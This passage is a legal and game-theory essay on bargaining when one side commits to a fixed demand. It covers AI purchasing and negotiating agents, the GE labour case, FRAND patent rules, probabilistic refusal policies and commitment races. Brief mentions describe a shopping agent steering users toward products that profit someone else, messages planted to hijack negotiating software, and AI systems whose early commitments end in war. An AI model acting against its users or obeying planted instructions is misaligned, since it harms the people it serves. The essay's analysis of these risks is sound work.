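Lawyers have also begun to draft rules for the buyer's side. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (European Law Institute, 2025) announced model rules for AI assistants that consumers use to make contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms that companies could eventually include in their contracts with each other.

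### Whether a buyer with an AI reader still needs protection

Many controls on standard terms exist because people don't read the terms. An AI agent could read Uber's 14 pages in seconds, look up the arbitration fees and warn a driver that starting a case would cost most of a year's income. If he still clicked "I agree", Uber could argue that the clause had not surprised him. Section 211 would also help him less, because if Uber knew his agent had read the clause, it would have less reason to think he would have refused it.

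This argument assumes that a person knows whatever his software has read. The law often treats a human agent's knowledge as the principal's, but UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. UNCITRAL considered a rule for establishing the state of mind of someone who uses such a system, but left the matter to judges. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* suggests that AI agents could strengthen customers' objections to standard terms. When machines place orders with each other, a person may never see important terms, so courts may be more receptive to arguments about adhesion and unconscionability, which they have usually rejected in online sales.

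A more radical view is that much of this text was never a contract. *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy* (2025), by Robin Bradley Kar and Xiaowei Yu, treats most privacy policies and terms of service as "pseudo-contract" that courts should not enforce, and *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* takes the same position. If this view is right, software having processed the text is a weak reason for courts to start enforcing it.

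The Canadian majority's discussion of independent advice applies well to AI agents. Advice can help someone understand a contract without making them any less desperate or dependent. A driver who knew about the US$14,500 would still have had to accept the clause or stop driving for Uber. If all the delivery apps used the same clause, as Kessler feared, comparing them would not help the driver either. Statutory fairness review therefore remains useful, because a term can create a significant imbalance even if the customer understood it.

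Where sellers offer different terms, agents could make competition work much better. Suppose a harsh refund clause costs buyers an average of $3 each and saves the seller $1 per buyer. A competitor without the clause needs to charge $1 more, and its customers come out $2 ahead. An agent told to find the lowest price will choose the seller with the harsh clause, but one that puts a value on refunds will choose the competitor. If enough buyers used the second kind of agent, Schwartz and Wilde's careful readers would no longer be one or two in a thousand. However, their argument holds only if sellers cannot tell who reads the terms. A seller that can recognise AI agents could offer them good terms and keep the harsh ones for people who shop for themselves.

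The agent must also be on the buyer's side. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from the CMA, warns that an agent might steer people towards products that are more profitable for someone else, and that users who rely on it heavily may stop checking its decisions. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* considers whether the company that provides the agent is legally the customer's agent, which would hold the company to a high standard of care. Providers may prefer a different relationship and can define it in their own terms of service, which are usually another standard form.

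An agent that negotiates could reduce its principal's legal protection. EU Directive 93/13 does not cover individually negotiated terms, so a consumer whose agent negotiates over a cancellation fee may later be unable to challenge it as unfair. The seller would have to prove that the negotiation was real, and the directive would still cover the rest of the form. UK law protects the consumer whether or not the term was negotiated. In Australia, a court can still treat a contract as standard-form if the customer could negotiate only minor changes, so a seller's software would gain little by conceding trivial points to make the contract look negotiated.

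## When refusing to move breaches a duty to bargain in good faith

Courts that review standard terms look at what the terms do and seldom ask whether the company would have listened to a request to change them, because general contract law does not require anyone to listen. The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992). Mr and Mrs Miles were selling a photographic processing company and its London premises, and the Walford brothers agreed in principle to pay £2 million. Mr Miles promised to stop dealing with other buyers if the brothers' bank confirmed that it would lend them the money. The bank confirmed this, but the couple sold to a company associated with their auditors for the same price. The Walfords, who thought the business was worth about £3 million, sued for the difference.

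The Walfords argued that Mr Miles's promise not to talk to other buyers obliged the sellers to keep negotiating with them in good faith. Lord Ackner, with whom the other four judges agreed, called such a duty "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". A negotiator may walk out, or threaten to, in the hope of a better offer, as long as he does not misrepresent anything. A judge also could not tell whether a seller had a proper reason for breaking off. A seller can validly promise not to talk to anyone else for a fixed period, but Mr Miles's promise had no end date. Even a valid promise would not have obliged him to talk to the Walfords.

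Under this rule, A can send B its demand for $6 and ignore every reply. But some fields of law impose a duty to bargain, and in those fields a fixed offer can be unlawful because of how the party making it treats the other side's reply.

### A duty to bargain without a duty to concede

The US National Labor Relations Act requires an employer and the union its workers have chosen to bargain with each other. Section 8(d) requires both to meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith about wages, hours and working conditions. In 1947 Congress added that this duty does not oblige either side to accept a proposal or make a concession. Some members feared that the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, had begun to judge which concessions employers ought to make.

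Two Supreme Court decisions explain what is left of the duty. In *NLRB v. Truitt* (1956), a manufacturer said that a raise of more than 2.5 cents an hour would put it out of business, but refused to show the union any figures. The court held that if such a claim is important enough to make, it is important enough to need some proof. In *NLRB v. Insurance Agents* (1960), the court held that the Board could not forbid a union to stage a partial strike at the insurer Prudential during negotiations, because economic pressure is part of collective bargaining. But it also said that both sides must make a serious attempt to resolve their differences. It added that Congress had wanted to keep unions from the "take it or leave it" attitude that the law already condemned in employers.

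A party may use its strength to get its terms and need not concede anything, but it can still break the law by its attitude. The Board and the courts had to explain how both could be true when they ruled on General Electric's way of bargaining.

### General Electric's one offer

The Second Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969) traces GE's bargaining method to a damaging strike in 1946, which ended in a settlement that GE later called a debacle. Lemuel Boulware, a GE vice president, urged the company to approach its workers as it did its customers. GE asked local managers what the workers wanted, researched the cost of various benefits, and put together one set of proposals, which it advertised heavily to employees and the public as a "fair, firm offer".

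The offer contained everything GE was willing to give. The company despised haggling, in which both sides open with demands they do not mean and the union takes credit for what the employer would have paid anyway. GE said it would change its offer if the union pointed out a fact GE had overlooked, but not because the union disagreed or went on strike. It also gave employees without a union the same benefits, so that nobody would gain by joining one.

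In 1956, Schelling had described union leaders doing something similar. By persuading their members that the employer can pay $2 an hour, they make it hard for themselves to settle for less. GE's advertising likewise made it hard for GE to change its offer.

In 1960 General Electric (GE) had about 250,000 employees, and the International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers represented about 70,000 of them. That June, before formal bargaining began, GE offered accident insurance that employees would pay for. It refused to negotiate the plan, and when the union objected, GE gave the insurance only to employees who had no union. GE called the union's demands "astronomical".

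GE showed the union its offer on 29 August. The union asked GE to hold back publicity until they had discussed possible changes, but GE agreed to wait only until it formally presented the offer the next day. Over the next two months, GE sent a typical employee at some of its larger plants more than 100 written messages.

GE kept rejecting union proposals as too expensive but refused to say what they or its own offer would cost. The union asked how many people would have benefited from one of GE's proposals over the previous two years. Philip Moore, the company's chief negotiator, replied, "Somewhere between zero and 100 per cent." On 28 September a union negotiator suggested moving some of the money in the offer into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to GE. Moore said that the company had told its employees this was the whole offer and "we would look ridiculous to change it at this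 late date".

The union went on strike on 2 October. GE then offered some local branches better terms for returning to work than it had offered the national negotiators. The union gave in on 22 October, signing a short agreement before it had seen the full text of the contract.

### What the Board and the court condemned

In *General Electric Co* (1964), the Board found that GE had broken the law by withholding information, dealing separately with local branches and refusing to discuss the insurance. It also found that the company's conduct as a whole showed bad faith, because GE had treated the union as a mere adviser, tried to turn its members against it, and deliberately put itself in a position where it could not give "unfettered consideration" to anything the union proposed.

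One Board member, Howard Jenkins, agreed that GE had acted unlawfully but objected to part of this reasoning. He saw nothing wrong with choosing a position in advance, announcing it and refusing to change it. Unions do much the same when they demand one standard contract from every employer in an area.

The Second Circuit upheld the Board's order in 1969, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. Judge Kaufman's opinion is narrower than the Board's. It allows an employer to make its best offer first, tell its employees about it, make no concessions and refuse to haggle. But an employer may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about its firmness that it is "unable to alter a position once taken". Kaufman thought GE had left itself unable to change its position on any subject it was supposed to discuss.

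He compared two employers. One tells his negotiator not to budge and then goes on a long holiday, while the other stays and gives the same order every day. Neither is bargaining in good faith. Schelling's buyer may rely on an absent board because he owes the seller nothing, but GE had a duty to hear the union out, which it couldn't do because of the same commitment that made its offer credible.

Judge Waterman agreed with Kaufman but put more weight on the advertising. In his view, GE could tell its employees that the offer was fair and that the company saw no reason to improve it, even to avoid a strike. But it could not advertise firmness as a policy in itself, because employees would conclude that the union was useless, and pride would then keep the company from changing its mind.

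The order required GE to bargain in good faith in future and to take back some strikers it had replaced. By then nine years had passed, and the parties had negotiated two more contracts. An employer that cared only about winning the 1960 negotiation would have had little to fear from such a remedy.

### Judge Friendly's objections

Judge Friendly agreed that GE had unlawfully withheld cost figures and bypassed the union's negotiators, but he rejected the finding of overall bad faith. Earlier courts had usually looked for a desire not to reach an agreement, and the Board's lawyer conceded that GE wanted an agreement. Friendly read "take-it-or-leave-it" as holding to a position without even listening to the other side. Section 8(d) allows a party to listen, consider the arguments and then refuse because it is confident of its strength.

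Friendly also thought the majority's rule would prohibit too much. A union that wins a good contract from one employer and announces that it will take no less from the others is as unable to retreat as GE was, and nobody had thought that unlawful. Kaufman did not explain how his rule would spare this union. One could distinguish GE by the number of subjects on which it had committed itself, but then the limit would be a matter of degree, and Friendly complained that the company could not tell from the ruling how much firmness or publicity was allowed.

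The judges disagreed about the facts as well. Friendly pointed out that GE had changed its offer several times, for instance by letting the union exchange part of a later raise for more holiday. The majority thought these changes were minor. Friendly also noted that GE had objected on principle since 1958 to the kind of unemployment benefit in the 28 September proposal, so it did not matter to the company that the change would cost nothing. Moore had also gone on to invite the union to bring something new or persuasive.

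Moore's remark about looking ridiculous is still good evidence for the majority, since embarrassment was the first reason he gave. The dispute over pensions also supports the majority. The union wanted pension increases to begin in October, with the new contract, and GE insisted on January. Its negotiators first said October would cost too much, then that they did not discuss costs, then that pension increases had always started in January, which was untrue. One of them finally brought up New Year's resolutions. Friendly himself thought the Board could have condemned this specific conduct.

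Friendly's last objection was that Section 8(c) of the Act protects the expression of views that contain no threat or promise of benefit. An employer may lawfully refuse to give in to a strike, and Friendly could not see why telling workers so before a strike vote should be unlawful. The majority answered that the Board may use statements as evidence if they bear on the conduct in question. That answer is fair insofar as the advertising helped explain why GE could not move, but it is a weaker defence of the Board's complaint that GE had disparaged the union.

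### Patent licences and the order of steps

European courts have gone further and prescribed the steps for negotiating licenses to standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to comply with a technical standard. The 4G phone standard LTE includes more than 4,700 of these patents, according to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-170/13 Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd v ZTE Corp* (2015). Their owners usually promise the standards body that they will license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. But an owner that can get an injunction, a court order stopping sales, may be able to extract far more than a fair royalty. If owners could never get injunctions, a phone maker could use the patents and put off paying.

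Huawei and ZTE discussed a licence for several months without agreeing, and in April 2011 Huawei asked a German court for an injunction. The CJEU's *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), a ruling by the EU's highest court, set out what each side must do:

1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The user says that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, stating the royalty and how it calculated it.
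4. The user responds promptly and in good faith. If it rejects the offer, it makes a specific written counter-offer on FRAND terms.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the user provides security for the royalties.

An owner that seeks an injunction without meeting its own duties in the negotiation may be abusing a dominant position, although it can still claim damages. A user that stalls can no longer raise that abuse as a defence. Neither has to accept the price the other proposes.

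Courts still disagree about how strictly the order matters. The European Commission argued in 2024 that courts should follow the sequence exactly, as Comparative Patent Remedies' *German Federal Supreme Court Rejects HMD's Appeal* (2026) recounts. Germany's highest civil court rejected that view on 27 January 2026. The law firm CMS's analysis, *The (German) FRAND saga continues*, explains that the user must remain willing to take a licence throughout the negotiation, and that one side's failure to do its part does not excuse the other. The user therefore has to answer even an offer that is not FRAND.

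In that case, the user asked about a lump-sum licence, then rejected the draft and insisted on running royalties. It first deposited only €10,000 as security and raised this to $1 million after the appeal hearing. The German judges saw no need to ask the CJEU for clarification, so CMS expects that any new reference must come from a court outside Germany.

The phone maker HMD insisted on separate licences from individual patent owners instead of one from a patent pool, a group of owners that license their patents together. In a Hamburg decision of 24 August, the Unified Patent Court (2026), which hears patent cases for many EU countries, held that such insistence can indicate unwillingness if the patent user gives no comprehensible reasons, does not conclude the separate licences within a reasonable time and provides no security.

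### A program that accepts no input

Suppose an employer uses software to negotiate with a union and offers a package worth $3 an hour per worker, with $2 in wages and $1 in pensions. In the simplest version, the program sends the offer and discards every reply. Kaufman and Friendly would both condemn this because nobody on the employer's side considers the union's replies.

A second version reads the replies and answers them courteously, but its code can accept only the original split. This looks more like bargaining, but nothing the union writes can affect the result. If the employer cannot change the code either, it has bound itself more thoroughly than Kaufman thought GE had through advertising. Leaving a manager with the power to change the code would not help much if the manager had decided never to look, as in the example of the employer on holiday. Waterman's reasoning fits less well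 if the employer keeps the lock secret, because he was mainly concerned with how advertising a policy of firmness affects the union's standing and the company's pride.

A third version will not go above $3 but lets the union move money between wages and pensions. It also sends a manager any evidence that the budget is based on a mistake, and the manager can change the limit. Section 8(d) entitles this employer to be just as firm about the total, but with this version a good argument could still change the offer. Such a program could have accepted the union's proposal of 28 September.

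These versions may be easier to tell apart than GE was to judge. The Board's examiner held 79 days of hearings, which produced a 10,000-page transcript. A reviewer with a copy of the program could send it various proposals and evidence and see whether any changed its decision. The reviewer would have to check which terms the program accepts and which matters it refers to a manager, because a language model can write a thoughtful reply to an argument that affects neither.

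An employer may have good reason to restrict what its program reads, since a message could contain instructions meant to hijack the program. The employer can address this risk by sending proposals to a person or a separate checking system. Blocking all messages also keeps out information that would make the program's demand look unwise, which can be an advantage when both sides are racing to commit.

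A owes B no duty to bargain, so A's firm could lawfully use even the version that discards replies, provided it avoided misrepresentation and duress. A phone maker negotiating over a standard-essential patent could not safely use that version. Its program may refuse a royalty it considers too high, but it has to answer the offer, make a counter-offer on FRAND terms, and arrange security if the patent owner rejects the counter-offer.

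## Policies for answering a committed demand

B can still influence what its counterparts demand through its response policy, a rule it sets before offers arrive for which ones to accept and which to refuse. The policy's value depends on what B gets from counterparts that insist on $6 anyway and on how many ask for less because they know the policy.

### Four policies for the $10 discount

B could accept any positive amount. Accepting is B's best reply once A has committed to demanding $6, but a counterpart that knows B's policy will demand $9.

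B could instead refuse anything below $5. A counterpart that knows this does best by asking for $5, but if it has already committed to demanding $6, both firms lose the discount. B also has to bind itself, or the refusal will not be credible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, proposed in his online novel *Planecrash* refusing only some of the time. B would accept a demand for $6 of the $10 discount slightly less than five times in six.

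Finally, B could make a counter-commitment, such as binding itself to accept no less than $6. If B commits before A does, A's best reply is to settle for $4. If A has already committed to $6, no split satisfies both, and B gets nothing. B would have to commit first more than two-thirds of the time to do better than it would by always conceding and getting $4.

| B's policy | B expects if A insists on $6 | A expects if it insists on $6 | A's best demand if it knows the policy |
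|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any positive amount | $4 | $6 | $9 |
| Refuse less than $5 | $0 | $0 | $5 |
| Accept $4 with probability just below 5/6 | Just under $3.33 | Just under $5 | $5 |
| Refuse less than $6 | $0 | $0 | $4 |

### Calculating the probability

Let *f* be the share that B thinks is fair for the counterpart and *d* the share the counterpart demands. If B accepts with probability *p*, the counterpart gets *p* × *d* on average. This is less than *f* when *p* is below *f*/*d*, so B accepts with a probability just under *f*/*d*. For a demand of $6 and a fair share of $5, *f*/*d* is 5/6, and the counterpart gets slightly less on average than the $5 it could have had for certain.

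Samin (2024), in *How to Give in to Threats without Incentivizing Them*, applies the same calculation to any demand:

| Demand | B accepts with probability just below | B expects about | B gets by conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $1 |

If B accepted any excessive demand more often than this, that demand would earn the counterpart at least as much as a fair one. One of Samin's readers considered accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, so that B would accept $4 out of $10 only 40% of the time. This also makes $5 the counterpart's best demand, but B would refuse half of all equal splits.

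If B accepted a $6 demand with probability exactly 5/6, the counterpart would expect $5 whether it demanded $5 or $6, so B has to accept slightly less often. The schedule in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* subtracts a small amount from the break-even probability for a demand of $6 and twice that amount for a demand of $7. If the small amount is two percentage points and the pattern continues, the counterpart expects $4.88 from demanding $6 and only $4.28 from demanding $9.

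Yudkowsky says the policy is not retaliation, since the other side may have made an honest mistake about what is fair. It is still a threat in Schelling's sense, because B says it may refuse $4 when it would rather have the money. A greedy agent could use the same formula. If B decided that A's fair share was $2, it would accept an equal split just under 40% of the time, and if A knew this, it would do best to ask for only $2. B therefore needs some other way to decide what is fair before it applies the formula.

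B must also carry out the refusals. When the random draw comes up "refuse", B has to give up $4 that it could still accept. If A expects B to relent, A will ignore the policy. B therefore needs some of the same commitment tools as A, and a way to show that it did not choose the result of the draw.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried something similar before a performance review. The employee told their boss that they would certainly stay if they got the top rating, but that the probability would be only 90% for an average rating, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if they were put on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll. The employee had offered to use a random number generator and publish a hash of its starting value so that the boss could check the draw later, but the boss thought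 this unnecessary. Two AI agents could routinely use this method to make their draws checkable.

### When occasional refusals pay

Suppose counterparts always demand $6 from an agent that concedes, but a fraction *s* of them would ask for only $5 if they knew that B sometimes refuses. Conceding gives B $4 every time. The policy gives B $5 from the counterparts that adjust and about $3.33 from the rest, so it does better if

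5*s* + 3.33(1 − *s*) > 4

This holds when *s* is greater than 0.4. An agent that always refuses less than $5 gets nothing from the counterparts that don't adjust, so it needs *s* to be greater than 0.8.

Both policies look better if counterparts would take more from an agent that concedes. If they would demand $9, occasional refusals earn more than conceding when more than 10% of counterparts adjust, and firm refusals do when more than 20% adjust. If the fair point is an equal split, the break-even fraction for occasional refusals always equals the share of the money that a conceding agent would get.

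If counterparts cannot see B's policy, none of them will adjust to it, and B loses about 67 cents on average each time one demands $6. If half of them can see it, more than 80% of that half would have to adjust for B to gain overall. B also loses if the counterpart can read the policy but cannot respond to it, as when a software company fixed the demand at $6 before the policy existed.

Samin thinks B should apply the policy even to early commitments, because making an exception for them encourages counterparts to commit early. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that a counterpart may reply that it has already locked in its demand, in which case B's announcement makes no difference to that deal. This is true, so refusing is worthwhile only if it affects other deals. For that to happen, the people who write the next counterpart's code would have to learn of B's policy and care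 about it. It is also disputed whether such policies would end the contest to commit first.

Counterparts may also know that some agents use the policy but not which ones. A mild penalty may not deter them then. Suppose agents that use the policy accept a demand for $6 80% of the time, while all other agents concede. A counterpart expects $4.80 from the first group and $6 from the second, so demanding $6 is better than asking for $5 until more than 83% of agents use the policy. If those agents always refused offers of less than $5, they would need to make up only about 17% of all agents to deter the $6 demand.

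Yudkowsky similarly argued, in the discussion of his post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), that the penalty has to be steep enough that a few agents willing to take a bad deal don't make it worthwhile to offer one to everybody. Accepting just under five times in six is therefore the right policy for an agent whose counterparts can read its code. An agent that counterparts can't tell apart from others has reason to refuse more often, although it bears the whole loss from its refusals and shares the benefit with every other agent.

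B also needs to see the demand clearly. A counterpart could ask for $5 and take another dollar through a fee that B overlooks. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, models a responder that sees the other side's claim imperfectly, and finds that less accurate information raises the risk of conflict. In repeated dealings, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the claimant knows what the responder saw, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder knows. Two agents could reduce this problem by exchanging a signed summary of the full price before B decides.

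### Alternatives, warnings and second offers

The ratio *f*/*d* applies when the counterpart gets nothing if B refuses. If the counterpart would instead get an amount *a* elsewhere, B should accept with a probability just below (*f* − *a*)/(*d* − *a*).

Suppose A could earn $2 elsewhere. The deal then adds only $8 to what the firms would have anyway, and splitting that gain equally gives A $6 and B $4. If A demands $7, B should accept just under 80% of the time, so that A expects slightly less than $6. If B ignored the $2 A earns after a rejection and accepted six times in seven, A would expect about $6.29 from demanding $7, which is more than the $6 from an equal split.

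When a refusal would badly hurt the counterpart, B can refuse much less often. Samin's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each expects a payoff of 2. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves, but loses 100 if they crash. The other driver can therefore make the commitment unprofitable by refusing to swerve about 3% of the time. Few principals would want their agent to accept even a 3% chance of a crash to deter other drivers.

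B should not refuse a demand merely because it sounds like an ultimatum, since A may only be giving a warning. Samin accepts this point from a commenter, who gives the example of a mortgage lender that says it will repossess a borrower's house if the borrower stops paying. Repossessing the house would be in the lender's own interest, so the borrower should pay. He makes an exception if somebody created that interest to extract a concession. This exception is close to Elhauge's test for contrived threats.

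Samin also advises an agent to refuse if it knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs. This is risky advice for an agent that buys things, because an ordinary shop with fixed prices doesn't reveal its costs either.

The policy fails if a counterpart can return with a better offer. Suppose A demands $9, planning to ask for $5 if B refuses. If B accepts the first demand five times in nine, A expects $7.22. Any chance of acceptance makes it worthwhile for A to try $9 first. As a remedy, the discussion of Samin's post suggests rejecting every opening demand that is too high, explaining the policy, and using the random draw only for the counterpart's final offer.

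B then has to know which offer is final. In the paper example, it can wait until just before the discount expires. In other negotiations, a company may have a good reason to come back after a refusal, perhaps because its alternative turned out worse than expected. An agent that never reopens a negotiation will miss such deals, but always reopening invites high opening demands. The commenter who raised this problem saw no policy that avoids both.

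### Honest disagreement about fairness

Suppose A's firm found the discount, and A sincerely believes this entitles it to $6. B thinks each firm deserves $5. If each refuses to take less than it considers fair, they lose the whole discount. With Yudkowsky's policy, B accepts A's offer about five times in six, so the firms lose only about a sixth of the discount on average, and A still gains nothing by exaggerating its claim.

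In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky had proposed a version without random refusals. In his example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each program gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

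Suppose the second program will cooperate in only three rounds, even if the first cooperates in all four. This would give the first program 9 and the second 14. Yudkowsky thinks the first should refuse, even though it would get only 8 without cooperation, because otherwise every program that reads its code will offer it the same deal. But the second program may honestly believe that a fair result is 11 for the first and 13 for itself. The first could then accept a deal that gives it 10 and the second 11. Both get more than 8, and the second gets less than the 12 that the first considers fair.

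Each side can prepare a list of such deals in advance, starting with the one it considers fair. Every later deal is worse for both sides, and the other side's payoff must fall at each step. If their ideas of fairness are not too far apart, the two lists should share a deal. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

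In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested a solution that wastes less. Each side receives what the other side thinks it deserves, so here the first program would get 11 and the second 12, instead of the 10 and 11 they get under Yudkowsky's solution. But the second program would get 12 whatever it said the first deserved, so it would lose nothing by claiming that the first deserved only 9. Under Yudkowsky's solution, that claim would reduce the second program's own payoff.

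Neither version specifies whether an agent should change its idea of fairness after many failed deals. The children in Yudkowsky's story gradually agree on what is fair by playing repeatedly. One of Samin's readers worried that an agent that learned this way would become exploitable again, while one that never learned might lose a lot in complicated negotiations. Samin thinks such learning makes sense among children who share a culture, but would not let an unfamiliar counterpart talk an agent into an unequal split.

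### Finding a fair share that does not reward threats

Most negotiations are less symmetrical than one between two firms in the same position, where an equal split seems natural. The CoCo value, an existing method, starts from a hypothetical fight in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, then divides equally what the two would gain by cooperating instead. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post from a 2022 series, looks for an alternative because this method rewards whoever can do more damage.

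Suppose A acquires a button that costs nothing to press and destroys $8 belonging to B's firm. In the imagined fight, A presses the button and gets $0, and B's firm loses $8. Cooperation would improve on this by $18 in total, and splitting that gain equally leaves A with $9 and B with $1. Every agent therefore has a reason to acquire such a button.

The ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", removes this incentive. It imagines that one side moves first and pays the other just enough to cooperate, assuming that the other would otherwise simply do what is best for itself. It then averages over who moves first. For two players, A gets

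(*M* + *E*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>B</sub>)/2

where *M* is the most they can gain together, and *E*<sub>A</sub> and *E*<sub>B</sub> are the most that each could extract by moving first. In the paper example all three are $10, so A gets $5. The button changes nothing. Pressing it would reduce the total gain by $8, but it would also reduce by $8 the amount that B could get for itself, so A could not extract any more than before.

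The ROSE value can also protect a party that urgently needs a deal. Suppose B's firm will lose $20 without the discount, and neither firm can pay the other anything beyond the $10. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard method that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal, would give A the entire discount. ROSE would still give each firm $5, because B's urgency does not change the most that either side could ask for.

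However, the result depends on how one describes the negotiation. If a baker has already baked a loaf and will throw it away unsold, one version of the calculation gives him a single cent for it, because withholding it from a customer doesn't benefit him and so looks like a threat. If one instead assumes that both must agree to any sale, ROSE sets the price halfway between what the loaf is worth to the baker and what it is worth to the customer. This is the baseline problem again, and the formula doesn't determine which description to use.

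ROSE also gives only partial protection against conditional threats, in which one side threatens to hurt the other if it doesn't concede. ROSE can still reward such threats, although the reward depends on how much the threatener stands to gain and not on how much harm it can do. Some games have several ROSE solutions. An agent could reasonably use ROSE to choose *f*, but it would still need a policy for counterparts that demand more.

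### When the commitment may be a bluff

Even if B can read A's code, it may not know whether A's firm has another way to close the deal. If B is sure that a bluffing counterpart would settle for $5 as soon as B refused, B should refuse when it thinks the chance of a bluff is above 80%. But a bluffing counterpart can instead wait to see whether B gives in first.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model bargaining in which each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type that always insists on a fixed share. Flexible bargainers imitate the stubborn ones, because once a bargainer reveals that it is flexible, it has to accept the other's demand. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede.

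Suppose A and B both demand $6, each has a 10% chance of being unable to accept less, and every hour of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%. In equilibrium, each flexible agent has about a 2% chance of giving in during any hour, at least at the start, which makes the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. Waiting an hour gives B a 2% chance of getting $6 instead of $4, which is worth 4 cents, but the delay costs it 1% of $4, also 4 cents.

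The 2% is B's estimate when it doesn't know whether A is flexible. The longer neither side concedes, the more likely each thinks it is that the other is truly stubborn. That probability rises from 10% to 27% after 50 hours, and after about 115 hours any agent still holding out must be stubborn. There is a 1% chance that both are stubborn, in which case they never agree. Because of the delay, a flexible agent expects only $4, the same as if it had given in immediately, and the two agents together lose more than $2 of the $10 on average.

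A small difference in reputation can have a large effect. If A's chance of being stubborn is 20% instead of 10%, B gives in at the start half the time. A flexible A then expects $5, while a flexible B still expects $4. When stubborn types are very rare but might make many different demands, agreement comes almost immediately and the more patient side gets more. If delay reduces a deal's value three times as fast for B as for A, A gets about $7.50.

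A bargainer is in the worst position when it is the only side known to be flexible. In a result that Abreu and Gul build on, the economist Roger Myerson showed that if the two sides can make offers frequently, such a bargainer gives in almost at once to an opponent that has even a small chance of being stubborn. An AI agent whose published code always accepts a positive amount puts itself in this position, so its counterparts need only a commitment that might be real to make it give in.

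Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory by adding stubborn types to the game. As the theory predicts, participants imitated them. Some instead gave way to the stubborn types in their opening demands.

### How people respond to low offers

Participants in Güth's 1982 experiment divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) reports that proposers offered 36.7% on average and that one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4.

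Oosterbeek and colleagues combined 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Average offers ranged from 26% in a study in Peru to 51% in a study in Japan. Responders rejected slightly fewer offers when more money was at stake. Increasing the total by about half reduced rejections only as much as raising the offer by one percentage point.

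The rejection rate was about 13 percentage points higher in experiments where responders had to say in advance which offers they would accept. So people seem tougher when they set a policy than when they have an offer in front of them. Participants who had played the game before made lower offers, but the rejection rate was no different.

A later paper, *Social preferences across different populations*, also reports an average offer of 40% and finds that most responders reject offers of 20% or less. They reject such offers more often than Yudkowsky's policy would, since it accepts $2 out of $10 almost 63% of the time. A proposer who demands $8 from a person therefore gets less than $4 on average, and would do better by offering an equal split.

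Proposers probably offer more because they could be rejected. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, people give away about 28% on average, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by the legal scholar Christoph Engel. Fairness or generosity can explain that much, and fear of refusal may explain much of the further 12 percentage points that proposers offer when the other player can refuse. Human responders benefit from this fear without publishing a policy, because proposers already expect people to turn down insulting offers. An AI agent that accepts any positive amount will lose that protection once its counterparts learn how it behaves.

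## Commitment races

An agent that yields to any binding demand does best by binding itself before its counterpart does. The counterpart can reason the same way, so both may rush to commit. This is a commitment race, in which the sides commit too early or make incompatible demands. Suppose A and B each write "never accept less than $6" into their code before either has read the other's. Their demands total $12, so neither firm gets any of the $10 discount.

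### Kokotajlo's argument

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo set out the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He starts with agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, so if it has to choose between $4 and nothing, it takes the $4, even if a counterpart deliberately forced that choice on it rather than bad luck. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards for giving in this way, and also bullies, because they make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in without retaliating.

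When two agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does. In the game of Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins. Reputation limits this in everyday life. A child may refuse to hand over lunch money, for instance, because giving in would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo thinks reputation may not be enough when a single encounter has very high stakes.

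Which agent commits "first" depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order in which they commit. If B can work out what A will commit to, B is already responding to that commitment, even if A hasn't made it yet. Thinking about a counterpart can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, which gives it a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

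Both agents would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When the two systems meet years later, they end up at war.

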